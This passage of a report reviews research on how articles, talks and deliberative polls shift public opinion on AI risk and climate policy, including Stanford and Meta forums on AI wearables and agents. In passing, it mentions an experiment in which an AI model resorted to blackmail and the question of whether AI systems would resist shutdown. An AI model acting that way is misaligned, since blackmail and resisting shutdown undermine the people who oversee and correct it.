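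Longer texts changed some opinions and not others. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans with no background in computing a packet of three articles. One surveyed catastrophic risks from AI, one covered Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, and one described Anthropic's experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail. Afterwards, readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, although much of the packet was about this.

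Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. It was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. Neither number measures the size of the change. The safety testing result is also less certain because people answered different questions before and after reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions drew more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall even if it hadn't changed. The question about society was the same both times.

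The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI, written either in human-like terms ("how they think") or in plainer ones ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Together with the result for the warning packet, this suggests that a text's content affects readers' opinions more than the terms it uses to describe AI, at least within one sitting.

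A person can also accept a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link between extinction and their own lives. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups, and they tested what would mobilise the public, not whether the danger is real.

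### How long the effect lasts

Kestin and Soares surveyed people as they left, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues also stopped at the end of the session. The best evidence on whether changes in opinion last is from 2016, when the blogger Scott Alexander asked roughly 3,000 of his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo.

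Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of all four AI essays were more concerned than readers of the placebo, with no clear difference between the four. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month, though more than a third of the original participants did not return for the follow-up.

Alexander anticipated one of the Harvard event's problems. He asked only half of his readers for their opinion beforehand, in case people remembered their first answer and adjusted the second to please him. The two halves gave similar results, so answering twice probably made little difference. Readers may still have answered to please him, since they could easily tell which side an essay was on and most of them liked his blog.

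In his results, readers with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for everyone. He did not consider the difference meaningful, even with about 1,000 people in the less familiar group. If newcomers are easier to persuade, the gap may be smaller than the Harvard table suggests.

Political persuasion seems to fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a language model set up to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, depending on the model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

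If the rise at Harvard faded at a rate within this range, between 2 and 4 of the 6.4 points would have remained in mid-April. Kestin and Soares could have checked by giving each person a random code to enter in a third survey, keeping the answers anonymous. By then, people would also have had time to look up what other researchers think.

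## Briefing papers, expert panels and small groups: deliberative polls on climate and AI

The Harvard audience chose to attend and spent about an hour with one expert. A *deliberative poll* takes much longer and starts with a random sample of the public. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly (*DeliberationBench*, 2026).

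A full version goes as follows:

1. A survey organisation recruits a random sample and asks for their opinions. It also surveys a second sample, the control group, which takes no part in the event.
2. The organisers write a briefing paper with background facts and arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views check it for accuracy and balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small, moderated groups.
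4. Each group chooses questions for the experts.
5. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of all the participants.
6. Both samples answer the original survey again.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for each topic.

Participants in a deliberative poll decide which questions the experts must answer, whereas the speakers in the Toronto debate largely chose which points to pursue. The Toronto organiser also declared a winner, but a deliberative poll has none, even if opinions change. Each participant gives a final opinion confidentially. Members of a *citizens' assembly* are also randomly selected and hear expert evidence, but they usually have to agree on joint recommendations, which puts more pressure on anyone in the minority.

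### Twelve hours on climate and energy

In September 2021, Fishkin's centre at Stanford and Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, held a national deliberative poll called America in One Room: Climate and Energy. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 962 participants and a control group of 661. The participants deliberated by video in 104 groups for 12 hours over six days, according to Helena's *America in One Room*.

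Software moderated the groups of about ten people. It limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet members to speak and intervened when someone was rude. Before a group moved on, the software asked its members whether they had covered the arguments on both sides. Each group then picked its two most important questions for the experts. 104 groups could produce 208 questions for a single session, far more than a panel can answer, so whoever selects or combines them has considerable influence.

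The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's briefing paper for participants, *America in One Room* (2021), treated science and policy differently. It stated that 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is raising temperatures, without a dissenting view alongside, but listed arguments for and against each policy proposal. The BBC's 2018 guidance on climate coverage makes much the same distinction.

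Fishkin and his colleague Larry Diamond gave the main figures in Persuasion's *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?*

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who agreed that human emissions cause rising temperatures | 35% | 54% |
| All participants who agreed | About two-thirds | About three-quarters |
| Average score on knowledge questions | 62% | 78% |

Opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Majorities of Republicans came to support "serious action" to cut emissions and a faster move to renewable energy, though most remained wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants.

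The control group hardly changed its views. Fishkin and colleagues identified the 27 questions on which the parties were most polarised, and participants' answers to 22 of them changed significantly compared with the control group's. This is much stronger evidence than the Harvard survey's, because both groups answered the questions twice and lived through the same summer of floods and wildfires. But participants had agreed to give up 12 hours, while the control group only had to fill in questionnaires. The researchers weighted the two samples to make them comparable, but weighting for traits such as age and education cannot remove a difference in how willing people were to reconsider.

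The briefing paper's sentence about the 97% consensus may also have caused some of the 19-point rise among Republicans, since in earlier experiments similar messages made people somewhat more convinced.

### A year later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in October 2022, just before the congressional elections. Participants who considered climate change more important to their vote were also more likely to want Democrats to control Congress. There was almost no such link in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation helped people vote according to their policy views.

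This evidence is weaker than the comparison made straight after the event. Among people who did not consider climate change important, participants were 23% less likely than the control group to favour Democratic control. Deliberation might have caused that difference, but the two groups were not alike. Someone who still finds the issue unimportant after 12 hours of discussion is probably more firmly opposed to climate policy than someone who has never discussed it. The researchers adjusted for party and earlier opinions, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Their follow-up analysis also focuses on voting, so it does not show how much of the new support for each policy lasted.

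### Forums on AI

Fishkin's group, now called the Deliberative Democracy Lab, has held forums on AI with Meta since 2023. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives detailed results for a November 2025 forum in which 319 Americans discussed AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees.

| Statement | Support | Opposition | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer should control when the glasses process and record | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |
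| The glasses should always process and decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 48.8% → 46.4% | 10.6% → 3.2% |
| There should be no rules for using them in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% | 8.3% → 0.4% |

The remaining participants placed themselves in the middle. Support for government control rose by 7 points, but the average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, which could be due to chance. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points over the same period, so much of the apparent increase in support may have come from undecided people picking a side.

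Participants were mostly stating preferences about rules. They worried about privacy, data leaks and people being filmed without their consent, which they could judge from their experience with phones. They learned some vocabulary, and the share who recognised a correct description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%. Their technical understanding barely improved. Only 47% could identify how AI models learn, up from 40%, and 13% knew what kind of data language models use, up from 12%. People can object to being filmed without knowing either of those things, but they need that kind of understanding to judge whether a future AI system would resist being switched off.

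Two other forums in late 2025 had a similar focus. In November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, took part, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones, unless users could approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

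A month earlier, 254 people had discussed a Colorado law on software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists their topics, which included workers' and consumers' rights and the legal duties of developers. None of these forums' published topics included the probability of an AI catastrophe.

A deliberative poll on AI extinction risk could still be useful if it asked how much evidence of safety a company should provide before releasing a powerful system, given that experts disagree about the danger. The answer depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, and participants' views would be worth having even though nobody can mark them right or wrong. Twelve hours of study would not enable lay people to settle whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%, since the forecasters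 and specialists still disagreed after two months.

### Who writes the briefing, and who pays

Rival experts can remove unfair claims from a briefing paper, but they are less likely to notice an assumption they all share. The climate paper used "net zero", the point at which people add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than they remove, as its reference point, and noted that most nations had already adopted it as a goal. Some of its arguments against a proposal came from people who wanted to go faster. For example, one objection to drawing up a long-term budget for the transition was that the country should solve an "existential threat" whatever it cost. A reader could be persuaded by the arguments in either column and end up more committed to net zero.

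The organisers can reply that their advisers had very different interests, including people from Shell and the oil services company Baker Hughes as well as the Environmental Defense Fund. However, several advisers also sat on the expert panels, so participants who doubted something in the briefing paper might put their question to someone who had helped shape it.

Fishkin and colleagues state that the project did not aim to move participants in any particular direction, but some of the organisers had strong views on climate change. Helena's page about the poll opens with a warning that the window for critical climate action is closing. In Stanford CDDRL's *Together For Our Planet* (2021), Diamond calls climate change "the most existentially important issue" facing humanity and says he is passionate about finding policies that would speed the move away from fossil fuels. Lenny Mendonca, whom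 the briefing paper lists under one of the partner organisations, later relied on the results in an article he co-wrote about Americans' support for climate policies (Tyson and Mendonca, 2021).

None of this makes the consensus figure wrong. It matters more for the policy questions, which have no agreed answer to check the result against. Outside evaluation would help, but Fishkin co-wrote the main study of the poll and invented the method, which Democracy Journal describes as "more or less owned and operated" by him.

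Meta has a commercial interest because it sells AI glasses. Participants in the wearables survey answered questions about who should decide how people use such glasses, but not about whether companies should sell them. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, more people thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after deliberating than before. The increases ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa in 2024 to 11.8 in Turkey the same year. In the wearables forum, the share rose from 38.2% to 47.2%.

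That may be a reasonable response to learning what AI can do, such as reading text aloud for people who cannot see it, but a slanted briefing would produce the same pattern. The wearables forum had a control group that could show how much opinion changed without the event, but the published comparison of participants with the control group covers only their characteristics and opinions at the start.

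Participants' satisfaction does not show that a forum was balanced either. In the wearables forum, 87% found the event valuable, while 20% agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group. People can usually tell when a moderator interrupts them unfairly, but they are unlikely to notice an argument that the briefing left out. Researchers outside the lab have begun to examine who commissions such projects and what they may discuss. The Living Library describes a paper by Malkin and Alnemr on projects driven by large technology companies.

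### When groups drift together

People's opinions tend to move closer together when they discuss an issue in a group. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which discussion reduced the distance between the most extreme opinions in each group, regardless of which of three ways participants had prepared. They may have learned from each other or wanted to fit in.

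A wish to fit in could explain part of the climate result. About two-thirds of participants already accepted that humans cause warming. If the organisers had formed groups of ten at random, the chance that a group began with a majority who accepted this would have been

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{10-k} \approx 0.79$$

Only about 8% of groups would have started with a majority who rejected the scientific view, and the rest would have been evenly split. So if every group had moved towards its own majority, the sample would have moved towards the scientific view, however good or bad the arguments were.

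The format offers some protection against this because participants answer the final survey in confidence, so nobody has to defend an unpopular answer to the group. Fishkin and colleagues also found that people whose belief in climate change and worry about it increased the most tended to change most on policy, and that this link was stronger among participants than in the control group. They interpret this as a sign that people were responding to reasons, but conformity could also change beliefs and policy preferences together. Groups that started with a sceptical majority would provide a better test, because pressure from their own members could not explain a move towards the scientific view. Probably only about eight of the 104 groups started that way, so the test would have to combine several polls.

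Even a group that responds only to reasons can agree on something false. The climate participants became more accurate on points researchers could check, but the briefing paper covered the same subject and directly stated the answer on human causes. This shows that they learned from an accurate paper, not that they would have noticed a mistake in a bad one. They also left with a stronger sense that they had "opinions worth listening to", and that confidence could grow just as much after a misleading briefing.

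Fishkin makes the more modest claim that the method shows what the public would think under good conditions. That claim concerns informed opinion, so a broadcaster who reported a poll's result as proof of a technical claim would be misusing it.

### Which part changes opinions?

Like the Harvard survey, the climate poll cannot show which part of the event changed people's minds. A 2017 South Korean poll provides a clue. Organisers asked a panel of citizens whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors, and surveyed them at several stages. Among people who had chosen a side, the share in favour of resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026).

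The small change therefore came before the main discussions. The discussions may still have had an effect, because the percentages leave out people who had not chosen a side, some of whom may have made up their minds during those three days, and equal numbers may have switched in each direction. But organizers of similar events can't assume that most of the persuasion happens in conversation. If the briefing matters more, the people who write it have more influence than the moderators do.

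Questions from participants may also improve accuracy less than organisers hope, since asking questions did not help the judges in the laboratory debates. Those judges worked alone, though, and a group of ten may think of better questions than one person.

### What organisers can borrow

The time required is the hardest part of these polls to copy. Helena publishes no cost per participant, but 962 people deliberating for 12 hours is more than 11,500 hours, before counting the work of recruiters, advisers and experts. Meeting online avoids the travel and accommodation needed for an earlier America in One Room, which brought 526 people to Dallas for three days in 2019. Replacing participants with language models is not yet a workable way to save money. Researchers built simulated citizens from the Korean panel's survey records, but the simulations reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions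 nor how those opinions changed.

Random recruitment is difficult for small organisations. Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* describes a would-be organiser who wanted to hold a citizens' assembly on AI safety but could not recruit people by lottery. If an event is popular, the organiser can instead use a lottery to choose among applicants. For example, if 400 people apply for 200 seats, the organiser can draw names at random and survey all 400. The applicants would still be unusually interested in the subject, but those who missed out would provide a proper control group at little extra cost.

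Group questions are also easy to borrow. An audience of 180, the size of the one at the Harvard talk, could split into 18 groups of ten, and each group could talk for ten minutes and submit one question. At three minutes each, the 18 answers would take 54 minutes, only slightly longer than the conversation and audience questions took at Harvard. The moderator should still bring prepared objections, because a lay group may not know which questions a specialist would find hardest to answer.

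Before an event on AI extinction risk, two researchers who disagree about it could approve a one-page briefing. It could list survey results and what AI systems have done in tests, then give the best arguments on each side. It would have fewer agreed facts than a briefing on climate change, but the speakers wouldn't have to spend time disputing them.

Organisers who want software to moderate the groups should expect some resistance. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that telling people AI would help run a discussion made them less willing to join and made them expect a worse discussion. Fishkin and colleagues report that people who have used the Stanford platform rate it at least as highly as events with human moderators, but people who dislike automated moderation may never have signed up.

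A broadcaster could film a deliberative poll, but viewers would probably change less than participants. Fishkin and colleagues expect taking part to have more effect than watching, particularly on polarised subjects. A programme could give its audience more to do by publishing the briefing a week ahead and inviting clubs, schools or workplaces to discuss it and send in questions. The presenter could then put the most common questions to both guests.
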